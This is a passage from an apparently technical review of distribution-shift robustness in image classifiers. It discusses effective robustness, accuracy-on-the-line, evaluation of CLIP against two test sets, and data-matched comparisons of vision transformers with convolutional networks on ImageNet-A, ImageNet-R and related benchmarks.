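All five BiT-M networks fall below the line, so their high scores on ImageNet-V2 are not evidence of a special resistance to distribution shift. ImageNet-21k may still have helped them. Djolonga and colleagues found that pre-training on more images from ImageNet-21k removed a quarter or more of the errors on ImageNet-V2, which is compatible with zero effective robustness if errors on ordinary images fell correspondingly.

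The effects were far larger on renditions, with effective robustness reaching up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R. The Instagram networks and Noisy Student stood well above the line on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Several ResNets pre-trained on ImageNet-21k or on YFCC100M, a public collection of 100 million Flickr items, had effective robustness near or below zero. Taori and colleagues warn that the extra data may contain renditions that ImageNet-1k lacks. When they wrote the paper, they could not estimate how common renditions were in the Instagram dataset.

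Such gains may also have sources other than familiarity with renditions. A network trained on ImageNet-1k alone with strong artificial distortions had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. An adversarially trained network with built-in noise filtering had 22.7 points, but its expected score was low because its ImageNet accuracy was below 70%. It was also 5.7 points more accurate on renditions than its ordinary counterpart.

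Across the models with extra data or a robustness technique, effective robustness on artificially corrupted images was only weakly correlated (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Orhan's large gains on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C therefore can't replace a test on natural images.

The same reasoning applies to ConvNeXt-B's gains from ImageNet-21k. On the logit scale, its ImageNet accuracy rose by 0.14 and its accuracy on renditions by 0.44. If the slope for renditions were 1, the gain in ordinary accuracy would account for 3.4 of the 10.7 points gained on renditions, and if it were 2, for 6.8. The slope would have to be about 3.2 to explain the whole gain, so some of it is probably effective robustness. Taori and colleagues found that, for models more accurate than the ResNet-50 used to filter ImageNet-A's images, each further point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on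 ImageNet-A. ConvNeXt-B's gain of 1.8 points on ImageNet would then account for at least 14.4 of the 16.8 points it gained on ImageNet-A. This is a rough estimate, because Taori and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy only on the 200 classes that the two tests share, but it suggests that the ImageNet-A gain, the largest in that comparison, contains little effective robustness.

### Why accuracies fall on a line

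Subtracting an expected score makes sense only if ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy for ordinary models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested this with more than 3,000 trained models. It fitted straight lines to the accuracies after a probit transform, which is much like the logit but based on the normal distribution. On ImageNet-V2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. On a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, it explained 99.7% among 1,060 models. For 162 models classifying satellite images from later years than those in their training data, it explained 98.4%.

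Old methods such as nearest neighbours and logistic regression fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, changing the settings or using anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set moved a model up or down the line but not off it. More data of the same kind therefore raises both accuracies together, and it doesn't explain why a model would rise above the line.

Miller and colleagues explain the regularity with a simplified case. Each image is a point in a space with d dimensions. The points of one class form a round cloud centred on μ, those of the other class form a cloud centred on −μ, and both clouds have spread σ. A linear classifier corresponds to a direction θ of length 1 in this space. Its ID accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The distribution shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of length β in a random direction Δ, and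 multiplies the spread by γ. The OOD accuracy of the classifier is then

Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ))

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen without knowledge of it. The term θ·Δ is therefore close to zero, shrinking in proportion to 1/√d. Dropping it leaves

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

The slope α / γ depends only on the shift, so every classifier falls on the same line. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, for example, any classifier with 90% ID accuracy should score about 81.5% after the shift.

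The derivation assumes that θ is unrelated to Δ, and pre-training can break that assumption. If the extra images carry information about the shift, training can tilt θ towards Δ and put the model above the line. In this simplified setting, that is the only way a classifier can be reliably above it. High effective robustness would then be a sign that the training data contained information about the shift, which is close to what domain contamination means. The result doesn't carry over directly to real photographs, which don't form round clouds, or to real networks, which aren't linear. Still, it gives a reason not to treat effective robustness as evidence that a test was unfamiliar.

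In Miller and colleagues' experiments, pre-training lifted models off the line on some tasks but not others. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite images became more accurate but stayed on the line. On photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, pre-trained networks followed a different line from networks without pre-training. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's varied viewpoints prepare a network for unfamiliar camera positions, which would not help with satellite images because they are all taken from directly overhead.

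### Where the line fails

Some distribution shifts produce no line. Miller and colleagues tested models that looked for tumours in slides of breast tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. An effective robustness score would be meaningless there. The line was also weak when Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, with an R² of 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, meaning the same pattern of variation across pixels. The simplified theory predicts this, since it requires the shift to stretch the clouds evenly in all directions. The trends were more linear for ImageNet-C than for the corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

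The relation between ID and OOD accuracy can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographic region was a misleading clue to the label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that had memorised all the noisy labels, those with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. Without the noise, or when training stopped before the networks had memorised it, the relation stayed positive. In a simulation with linear classifiers, more training data raised ID accuracy whether or not the labels were noisy, but with noisy labels it lowered OOD accuracy. Pre-training on weakly labelled collections such as JFT-300M might have a similar effect, but the experiments don't show that it does, because they used much heavier noise than JFT's and complete memorisation.

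A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that spurious correlations bend the line relating ID and OOD accuracy into a moon shape. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test that penalized models for relying on spurious correlations should not show a strong positive relation between ID and OOD accuracy, so a benchmark with a neat line probably doesn't test for that weakness. The ICLR 2026 version keeps this conclusion and calls the observed pattern an artifact of misspecified OOD datasets.

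A close linear relation between ID and OOD accuracy can also be an average of opposite trends. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched widely used test sets for groups of images on which models with higher ID accuracy do worse. They found such groups in all kinds of benchmarks, some containing more than half of the test set. A search for negative relations could turn up a few by chance in a large and varied test set, but chance is a less convincing explanation for large groups whose images share recognisable content. For pre-trained models, an effective robustness of zero may therefore hide a real gain on some images and a real loss on others.

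An evaluator should therefore check how well the line fits before interpreting distances from it. When OOD labels are missing, *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead measures how often pairs of models give the same answer on ID and on OOD images. When accuracies follow a line, these agreement rates follow one too, with the same slope and intercept. The exceptions don't undermine the line for ImageNet-V2, where the fit is nearly perfect. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still cites effective robustness as a reason to use ordinary accuracy as a strong baseline.

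### Which test set counts as ordinary?

ImageNet accuracy is the obvious measure of ordinary accuracy for a network trained on ImageNet-1k, but a less obvious one for zero-shot CLIP. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that the choice of measure can reverse which models appear more robust. They used ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test to compare 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million image-text pairs.

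With ImageNet as the ordinary test, the models trained on YFCC mostly scored higher on ImageNet-V2 than ImageNet-trained models of the same ordinary accuracy, and so appeared more robust. Shi and colleagues then built a second ordinary test from YFCC images. When they compared the same networks, with the same ImageNet-V2 scores, by accuracy on that test, the ImageNet-trained models mostly appeared more robust.

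The reversal occurs because a model tends to do worse on a test set that doesn't match its training data. If an evaluator uses that low score to measure the model's ordinary accuracy, the expected OOD accuracy will be too low, and the model will appear to do better than expected. Miller and colleagues had seen something similar when they tested networks on CIFAR-10 that had been trained on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. These networks lost less accuracy than usual between the original CIFAR-10 test set and its newer version, presumably because they hadn't been trained specifically for the original.

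Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from two ordinary tests at once, one matching each training set:

logit(OOD accuracy) = w₁ · logit(accuracy on test 1) + w₂ · logit(accuracy on test 2) + b

The baseline is now a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is the distance above or below it, still measured in percentage points of accuracy. Fitting a plane requires models with many different combinations of the two accuracies, so the team trained networks on fractions of each dataset and on mixtures of both. Because YFCC has no class labels, they matched its captions to ImageNet class names and set aside a balanced selection of the matched images for testing. They did the same with 15 million image-text pairs from LAION, a public collection gathered from the web.

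The change is largest in the comparison between ImageNet and LAION models. The table gives the quality of the fit over 107 models and the average effective robustness of the 14 trained only on LAION.

| Shifted test | R², ImageNet only | R², ImageNet and LAION | LAION models' effective robustness, ImageNet only (points) | LAION models' effective robustness, both (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
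| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | | | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Based on ImageNet accuracy alone, the LAION models were on average 5.96 points more robust than expected. When the formula included both tests, that average fell to 0.00, with a remaining gain on ObjectNet and a loss on sketches. For YFCC models, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77. In a smaller-scale comparison, ImageNet models' advantage over CIFAR-10 models on a newer version of CIFAR-10 fell from 3.91 points to 0.56. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models do not have greater effective robustness than standard classifiers.

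### Does the second test remove too much?

Part of this result may come from how the regression works. Models trained on LAION do relatively well on the LAION test and models trained on ImageNet do relatively badly, so LAION accuracy partly indicates which dataset a model was trained on. A regression that includes such an indicator will tend to absorb any difference between the groups, whatever caused it. It cannot absorb every difference, however, because a single value of w₂ must also suit the 56 models trained on mixtures and the models trained on fractions of one dataset. The fitted plane describes all of them with an R² of 0.982 on ImageNet-R, so it reflects a real regularity.

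Models that played no part in the fitting provide a better test. Shi and colleagues downloaded CLIP models that other researchers had trained on LAION and released through OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The models' average effective robustness was 22.59 points with ImageNet as the only ordinary test, but 1.30 with both tests. It fell from 38.92 to −1.31 on sketches and from 39.80 to 7.49 on the renditions in ImageNet-R. The second test thus accounts for most of these models' apparent robustness too, although some remains unexplained on ImageNet-R.

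A more serious problem is that the LAION test may include drawings and paintings as well as photographs. Shi and colleagues selected its images by their captions, so a web picture captioned "watercolour of a goldfish" could qualify as a goldfish as easily as a photograph could. They assume that ImageNet, YFCC and LAION images are closer to one another than to sketches, but they don't report how many of the LAION test images are renditions. If many are, a high score on the LAION test already reflects skill at recognising drawings. Adjusting for that score would then subtract the benefit that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are supposed to measure.

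The pattern of the fits makes this plausible. For models involving LAION, ImageNet accuracy alone was a poor predictor of accuracy on renditions (R² = 0.216) and sketches (R² = 0.281), but a good one on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which contain photographs. For models involving YFCC, it was a good predictor on all four tests, with an R² of 0.879 on renditions and 0.928 on sketches. LAION training evidently helps specifically with depictions in a way that YFCC training does not, and the most obvious explanation is the drawings among the training images. One way to check would be to remove every rendition from the LAION test and fit the plane again. If the LAION models then rose well above the plane on ImageNet-R, the original adjustment had hidden a benefit of training on drawings.

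Whether hiding that benefit is a mistake depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether CLIP's method of learning from text makes a network robust should adjust for what the network learned from its data, and the near-zero results are good evidence that the method doesn't. But to test whether web images improve the recognition of drawings, researchers should not adjust for the LAION score, because that score lies on the causal path from the data to the outcome. A user who only needs a model that can classify drawings can compare the raw OOD accuracies.

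The method also requires an ordinary test set that matches the training data of every model in the comparison, so it can't be used for models with private training sets, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Outsiders can therefore calculate the effective robustness of ResNeXt-WSL, SWSL, BiT-L and Noisy Student only against ImageNet. The distortion should be smaller for these models than for zero-shot CLIP, because they were trained on ImageNet-1k as well as the extra images, but nobody outside Facebook and Google can measure how much remains.

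## Are transformers more robust than convolutional networks when the data are matched?

From 2021 onwards, several groups compared transformers with convolutional networks trained on the same images, to separate the effect of a transformer's design from that of its data. They disagreed, mainly because each group held different things equal: network size, ordinary accuracy, the preparation of the test images, or the training recipe. A recipe is everything about training except the network and the images. It includes the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the number of epochs (passes through the training set) and any distortions applied to the images. The best-matched comparisons do not show that either family is generally more robust.

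### The same three datasets for both families

Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) tested ViTs and the ResNets of the BiT family in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*. They used versions of both pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M, all fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The data were therefore matched, but each family was trained with its developers' own recipe. The table compares a ViT-L with 16-pixel patches (307 million parameters) and a ResNet-101 of triple width (401 million). The ImageNet-C column gives plain accuracy, so higher is better.

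| Pre-training set | Network | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | ViT-L | 76.5% | 49.3% | 17.9% | 6.7% |
| ImageNet-1k | ResNet-101x3 | 80.3% | 53.4% | 24.5% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-L | 85.1% | 70.0% | 40.6% | 28.1% |
| ImageNet-21k | ResNet-101x3 | 84.5% | 63.1% | 35.9% | 25.0% |
| JFT-300M | ViT-L | 87.1% | 76.1% | 65.3% | 44.0% |
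| JFT-300M | ResNet-101x3 | 86.3% | 69.2% | 62.6% | 40.2% |

The ResNet did better than the ViT on every test when both were trained on ImageNet-1k alone, and the result reversed on every test with either larger dataset. The ranking thus depends on the amount of training data, and a comparison at one data size can't settle which design is more robust in general.

The ResNet led in the first pair at least partly because it was more accurate on ImageNet itself, where the ViT-L was 3.8 points behind. A smaller ViT-B and an ordinary-width ResNet-101 are a better comparison, because both reached about 78% on ImageNet without extra data. The ViT-B was 2.0 points better on corrupted images, 1.1 points worse on renditions and 0.7 points better on ImageNet-A, so the two were nearly even.

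After pre-training on ImageNet-21k, the ViT-L was only 0.6 points more accurate than the ResNet-101x3 on ImageNet but 7.0 points more accurate on corrupted images, a gap that ordinary accuracy can hardly explain. Its lead of about three points on ImageNet-A is smaller than its ImageNet accuracy would predict. Taori and colleagues found a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A for each point on ImageNet, so a 0.6-point lead on ImageNet should correspond to about five points on ImageNet-A. A larger ResNet with 965 million parameters also beat the ViT-L on ImageNet-A, scoring 30.0%, and came within a point of it on renditions. The ViT-L stayed clearly ahead of this larger ResNet only on corrupted images.

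Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that, with JFT-300M, ViTs improved faster than ResNets as the networks grew. With ImageNet-21k, this was true only on ImageNet-C. To test deliberate attacks, they altered each pixel by at most one gray level, in eight steps. With ImageNet-1k training, the ViT-L kept 13.0% accuracy and the ResNet-101x3 7.3%. With ImageNet-21k the scores were 16.2% and 14.4%, and with JFT-300M they were 19.7% and 19.5%. These attacks used only 1,000 images, so the last two differences may be noise, but the transformer's lead clearly did not grow with more data.

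### What happens when the data are not matched

Some studies gave the transformers more data than the convolutional networks. Pinto and colleagues criticise a 2021 study by Morrison, Gilby and colleagues for this, because it compared transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k. They also criticise another comparison for including only very simple convolutional networks.

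The scores in the table above illustrate how much such a mismatch can matter. If the ViT-L from the ImageNet-21k rows is compared with the ResNet-101x3 from the ImageNet-1k rows, the transformer leads by 16.7 points on corrupted images, 16.2 on renditions and 19.1 on ImageNet-A. When both models come from the ImageNet-21k rows, the leads are 7.0, 4.7 and 3.2 points. The extra data would account for more than half of the apparent advantage on corrupted images and more than four-fifths of it on ImageNet-A.

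### A fourfold lead on ImageNet-A

Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, did match the pre-training data and reported a much larger advantage for transformers. They compared publicly available ViT and BiT models, all pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. Their ViT-L had 305 million parameters, and the comparable BiT, again a ResNet-101x3, had 388 million. The two used similar amounts of computation and had nearly the same published ImageNet accuracy, 85.15% and 84.7%. On ImageNet-A the ViT-L scored 28.10%, which Paul and Chen give as 4.3 times the BiT's score, implying about 6.5% for the BiT.

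ViT's developers trained with the Adam optimizer and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, while BiT's developers used an older optimizer and no dropout. But this difference is unlikely to be the main problem with the fourfold lead, because Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested the same two designs with the same pre-training data and got 28.12% for the ViT-L and 24.97% for the ResNet. Their ViT-L score almost exactly matches the one behind the fourfold lead, but their ResNet score is nearly four times as high. Pinto and colleagues got either 27.11% or 53.12% for a BiT ResNet-101x3 on ImageNet-A, depending on how they prepared the images.

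Image preparation probably explains part of the low score. In a separate experiment on 1,000 ordinary validation images, Paul and Chen measured 79% accuracy for the BiT, far below its published 84.7%, and 83% for the ViT-L. Pinto and colleagues obtained 78.20% for this BiT design with a standard preparation procedure that suits it badly and 84.19% with the recommended one. Other differences in the evaluation must also have mattered, since even the unsuitable procedure gave 27.11% on ImageNet-A. Some evaluators may have let a model choose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and others only among the 200 that occur in ImageNet-A.

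The evidence for a transformer advantage is stronger on corrupted images. Paul and Chen report a mean corruption error of 45.45 for the ViT-L and 58.27 for the BiT, where lower is better, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found that transformers did better. Noisy Student, a convolutional network, scored 28.3, far better than either the ViT-L or the BiT, but its training included strong image distortions.

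Paul and Chen attribute ViT's robustness to both pre-training and self-attention, the part of a transformer that lets image patches exchange information. Their results support the pre-training explanation more clearly. A ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k scored 21.7% on ImageNet-A and 41.8% on renditions, compared with 8.6% and 28.2% for one pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. A small ViT trained on ImageNet-1k beat a ResNet-50 by 4.3 points on ImageNet-A and by less than one point on renditions.

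### Equal size and recipe, without extra data

Training without pre-training is one way to rule out differences in pre-training data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer with a recipe designed for training without extra images, on ImageNet-1k alone. The ResNet-50 has 25 million parameters and the DeiT-S has 22 million. After 100 epochs they reached 76.9% and 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet, so they were closely matched in size, data, training time and ordinary accuracy.

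The team first tested robustness to deliberate attacks, after adversarially training both networks. Against a 100-step attack, DeiT-S had 40.3% accuracy and the ResNet-50 had 32.3%. They then changed the ResNet's activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. They replaced ReLU, which ResNets normally use and which has a sharp corner at zero, with GELU, the smooth function that transformers use. With GELU, the ResNet-50 also reached 40.3%.

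The second attack covered up to a tenth of the image with textured patches. DeiT-S scored 47.7% and the ResNet-50 scored 19.7%, but their training images had been altered differently. DeiT's recipe randomly distorts the images and uses CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another. When the team trained the ResNet-50 with CutMix and random distortions, it scored 52.4%, so this gap, like the first, closed without self-attention.

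OOD accuracy was different. For these tests, the team tried three training recipes for the ResNet-50. Stylized-ImageNet, the last test in the table, replaces the texture of each picture but keeps the shapes. ImageNet-C scores are again mean corruption errors.

| Network | Recipe | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Usual for ResNets | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
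| ResNet-50 | Same as DeiT-S | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Best combination found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S | Its own, shortened | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

The best recipe for the ResNet kept its usual optimizer, lowered the learning rate more smoothly and added two kinds of image distortion. Changing only the recipe removed about a third of the gap to DeiT-S on ImageNet-A and more than half of it on the other two OOD tests. Bai and colleagues concluded that the recipe was not the key to the gap, which understates its effect. However, DeiT-S remained ahead on all three tests, even though the team gave the ResNet an advantage by picking its recipe based on OOD scores.

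Bai and colleagues credit the remaining gap to the transformer's self-attention-like architecture, based on two further experiments. In the first, they trained a ResNet-50 student to reproduce the outputs of a DeiT-S teacher, and vice versa. The ResNet-50 student reached only 5.2% on ImageNet-A, while the DeiT-S student reached 10.9%, so robustness depended more on the student's architecture than the teacher's. In the second, they put a small transformer on top of part of a ResNet-18. This hybrid beat the ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 on Stylized-ImageNet. Both experiments suggest that the architecture matters, but they don't isolate the effect of self-attention, because transformers also cut the image into patches, use different activation functions and arrange their layers differently.

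The gap also depends on whether the models are matched by size or by accuracy. After 300 epochs of training, DeiT-S surpassed the ResNet-50 in ordinary accuracy, so Bai and colleagues compared it with a ResNet-101, which is about twice the size of DeiT-S and scored 80.2% on ImageNet to its 79.9%. DeiT-S was then only 1.6 points better on ImageNet-A and 3.2 points better on Stylized-ImageNet. The transformer was therefore slightly more robust than a ResNet of similar accuracy and much more robust than one of similar size, though its higher accuracy accounted for part of the latter gap.

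### Convolutional networks with parts borrowed from transformers

Two members of the same team, Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie, soon helped overturn the conclusion about self-attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of a transformer that a convolutional network could also use. They trained every network on ImageNet-1k only, using DeiT's full 300-epoch recipe, and kept computation close to that of DeiT-S.

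They began with four modern variants of the ResNet. All four use depth-wise convolutions, in which each filter processes a single channel of the image's features, so that the network needs fewer calculations. They then made three changes:

- They cut the image into separate squares of 16 by 16 pixels at the entrance of the network, as ViT does. A ResNet normally starts with overlapping filters.
- They enlarged the filters inside the network from 3 by 3 to as much as 11 by 11 positions, which lets each one combine information from a wider area.
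- They removed two of the three activation functions and two of the three normalisation layers from each block of the network. Normalisation layers rescale the features, and transformers have fewer of them.

The table shows the results for the most successful variant.

| Network | ImageNet-1k | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C (lower is better) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
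| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 9.9% | 51.2 | 39.2% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% | 29.1% |
| Modern ResNet, before the changes | 79.7% | 12.9% | 47.9 | 42.9% | 30.8% |
| Modern ResNet, with all three | 79.2% | 20.2% | 40.9 | 48.7% | 35.2% |

The finished network contains no self-attention, yet it beat DeiT-S on all four OOD tests, although its ordinary accuracy was slightly lower. Before the changes, it was already slightly ahead on renditions and sketches. The other three variants also beat DeiT-S on every OOD test.

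In this variant, the square patches alone raised accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 12.9% to 17.0% but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.8 points. Removing the extra activation and normalisation layers raised accuracy on renditions from 42.9% to 47.2% and also improved ordinary accuracy. The benefit of larger filters levelled off as they grew. With DeiT-S as the teacher, the rebuilt networks were also more robust than DeiT-S itself, unlike the plain ResNet-50 in the earlier experiment.

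The convolutional lead is probably exaggerated. Wang and colleagues tried many placements of the layers and kept those that did best on these same tests, but they did no such search for DeiT-S. They also did not report results for ImageNet-A, where DeiT-S had its largest relative lead over the ResNet-50. Still, the experiment shows that a network can match a transformer's robustness on corruptions, renditions and sketches without self-attention. It also shows that architecture matters when the data are fixed. With the same images and recipe, the rebuilt network scored 9.5 points more than the ResNet-50 on renditions, which is close to what ImageNet-21k pre-training added to ConvNeXt-B.

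### The best recipe for each family

Pinto and colleagues compared convolutional networks and transformers pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, each with the training recipe its developers found best. They used 13 trained networks from timm: six BiTs, three ConvNeXts, two ViTs and two Swin Transformers. The table shows the large versions of ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin, all tested with the same standard image preprocessing.

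| Network | Type | Parameters | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 196 million | 86.29% | 76.77% | 58.23% | 64.57% | 50.08% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 195 million | 85.83% | 76.65% | 59.52% | 64.24% | 48.87% |
| ViT-L | Transformer | 304 million | 84.38% | 74.28% | 47.08% | 61.54% | 45.96% |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are within about 1.3 points of each other on every test. The two transformers differ by far more, 12.4 points on ImageNet-A, so a network's family is a poor guide to its score. At the smaller size, ConvNeXt-B beat Swin-B on all four OOD tests, with or without ImageNet-21k pre-training. The ViT-B trailed both by a wide margin, but it reached only 78.0% on ImageNet. Bhojanapalli and colleagues measured 84.0% for a ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and 77.9% for one without it, so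 this ViT-B does not represent its design well.

Pinto and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner", and their conclusion covers calibration error as well as accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. The ViTs had the smallest calibration error on ordinary images, Swin-L had the smallest on renditions and ImageNet-A, and ConvNeXt-B had the smallest on ImageNet-V2.

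They also tested the idea that self-attention protects a network from shortcuts because it can take in the whole image at once. Each training picture combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, for example a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to give the answer. After training, they randomized either the digit or the photograph. Randomizing the photograph hardly affected any of the 13 networks, whose accuracy stayed between 95.7% and 100%. Randomizing the digit reduced all of them to between 48% and 53%, about as good as guessing. Both the transformers and the convolutional networks had learned the digit, which was the easier half, and largely ignored the photograph.

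On pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, ViT-L scored highest, at 47.2%. But Swin-B, also a transformer, scored 27.0%, below the convolutional networks ConvNeXt-B (30.6%) and the largest BiT (37.2%). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-attention alone makes a network rely on shape.

### Equal recipes or best recipes?

Bai and colleagues disagree with Pinto and colleagues partly about what makes a comparison fair. If both models are trained with the same recipe, a difference in robustness can't come from the recipe alone, so equal recipes are the natural choice for isolating what an architecture contributes. But a recipe developed for one architecture can harm another. Switching the ResNet-50 to AdamW, the optimizer used for DeiT, lowered its ImageNet accuracy by a point and made it slightly worse on all three OOD tests. In the experiments with attacked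 images, training DeiT-S with the ResNet's recipe lowered its accuracy on unattacked images by 6.6 points.

Pinto and colleagues object that Bai and colleagues shortened DeiT's training from 300 epochs to 100 and dropped several of its techniques. This made the conditions more equal but left both networks weaker than the versions people use. DeiT-S reaches 79.9% on ImageNet with the full training, compared with 76.8% under the reduced recipe. The comparison by Pinto and colleagues is more useful for choosing a network, because people will use each design with its best recipe. However, it doesn't separate the effects of architecture and training recipe. ConvNeXt's developers borrowed much of their recipe from transformers, while the BiT models date from 2019, so the large gap between these two convolutional designs may be due in large part to training.

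A fairer test would give every architecture the same amount of tuning, on images not used in the final test. Bai and colleagues did part of this by searching for a better ResNet recipe, but they did not do the same for the transformer, and they used the test scores to choose. With pre-training, a fairer test also takes a lot of compute, because each recipe has to run on the larger dataset.

Matching the size of the networks is no easier. A ViT-L with 32-pixel patches and one with 16-pixel patches both have about 305 million parameters, but the 16-pixel model needs four times the computation because it divides the image into four times as many patches. Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported that, with ImageNet-21k pre-training, the 16-pixel model scored 28.1% on ImageNet-A and the 32-pixel model scored 19.0%. Whether transformers come out ahead in a comparison at equal parameter counts could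 therefore depend on the patch size. Pinto and colleagues tried two mathematical measures of complexity in place of the parameter count and found neither usable across network families.

### The preparation of test images

How test images are preprocessed can also affect the comparison. The standard procedure for ImageNet shrinks a test image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. When Pinto and colleagues instead used the settings that timm recommends for each network, ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT scores barely changed, but BiT scores changed enough to alter the ranking.

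| Network | Image settings | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | Standard | 74.03% | 62.70% | 10.97% | 39.87% | 27.34% |
| BiT-R50x1 | Recommended | 80.05% | 67.98% | 26.89% | 38.98% | 24.72% |
| BiT-R152x4 | Standard | 78.16% | 67.12% | 30.84% | 47.57% | 35.08% |
| BiT-R152x4 | Recommended | 84.49% | 74.36% | 58.52% | 54.06% | 41.17% |

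With the standard settings, the largest BiT is 16 points behind ViT-L on ImageNet-A. With the recommended settings, it is 12 points ahead of ViT-L and almost level with Swin-L, even though the networks and their pre-training are unchanged. However, the recommended settings made the smallest BiT slightly worse on renditions and sketches.

A single procedure puts a network at a disadvantage if its developers trained it for larger images. Separate settings avoid this, but somebody may have chosen them by trying several on the test set. For that reason, Pinto and colleagues used the standard procedure for their main results and reported the alternative in an appendix. Their overall conclusion about ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin is the same with both. For BiT, however, and so for most comparisons from 2021, a result means little unless the evaluator gives the settings.

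Fine-tuning at a higher resolution has a similar effect on the newer networks. Fine-tuning on 384 by 384 pixel images raised ViT-L's score on ImageNet-A from 46.4% to 63.1%, and ConvNeXt-B's from 52.6% to 63.3%. Pre-training on ImageNet-21k had raised ConvNeXt-B's score by 16.8 points, so the effect of a mismatch in resolution could easily be mistaken for a large part of a pre-training effect.

### A test made from a ResNet's mistakes

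ImageNet-A is biased against ResNets because its makers kept only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Other ResNets trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so they score badly too. A network of a different design may fail on different images, some of which were left out because the ResNet-50 classified them correctly. It can therefore score higher without being more robust. Bhojanapalli et al. and Pinto et al. both warn that this makes comparisons between ResNets and other designs unfair.

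The filter also explains why the ImageNet-A results that Taori and colleagues plotted do not follow one straight line but bend at the ResNet-50's accuracy. Networks less accurate than the ResNet-50 fail on nearly every image, because the filter removed the easier ones. Above that accuracy, networks begin to correctly classify images that the ResNet-50 got wrong, and their scores climb steeply.

Bai and colleagues compare a ResNet-50 and a transformer with the same ImageNet accuracy, close to this bend, where small differences in ImageNet accuracy can accompany large differences on ImageNet-A. Their ResNet-50 rose from 3.2% to 8.8% on ImageNet-A when longer training with DeiT's recipe improved its ImageNet accuracy by just 1.2 points. The ratio between two such low scores is therefore a poor measure of robustness, including DeiT-S's nearly fourfold lead over the ordinary ResNet-50.

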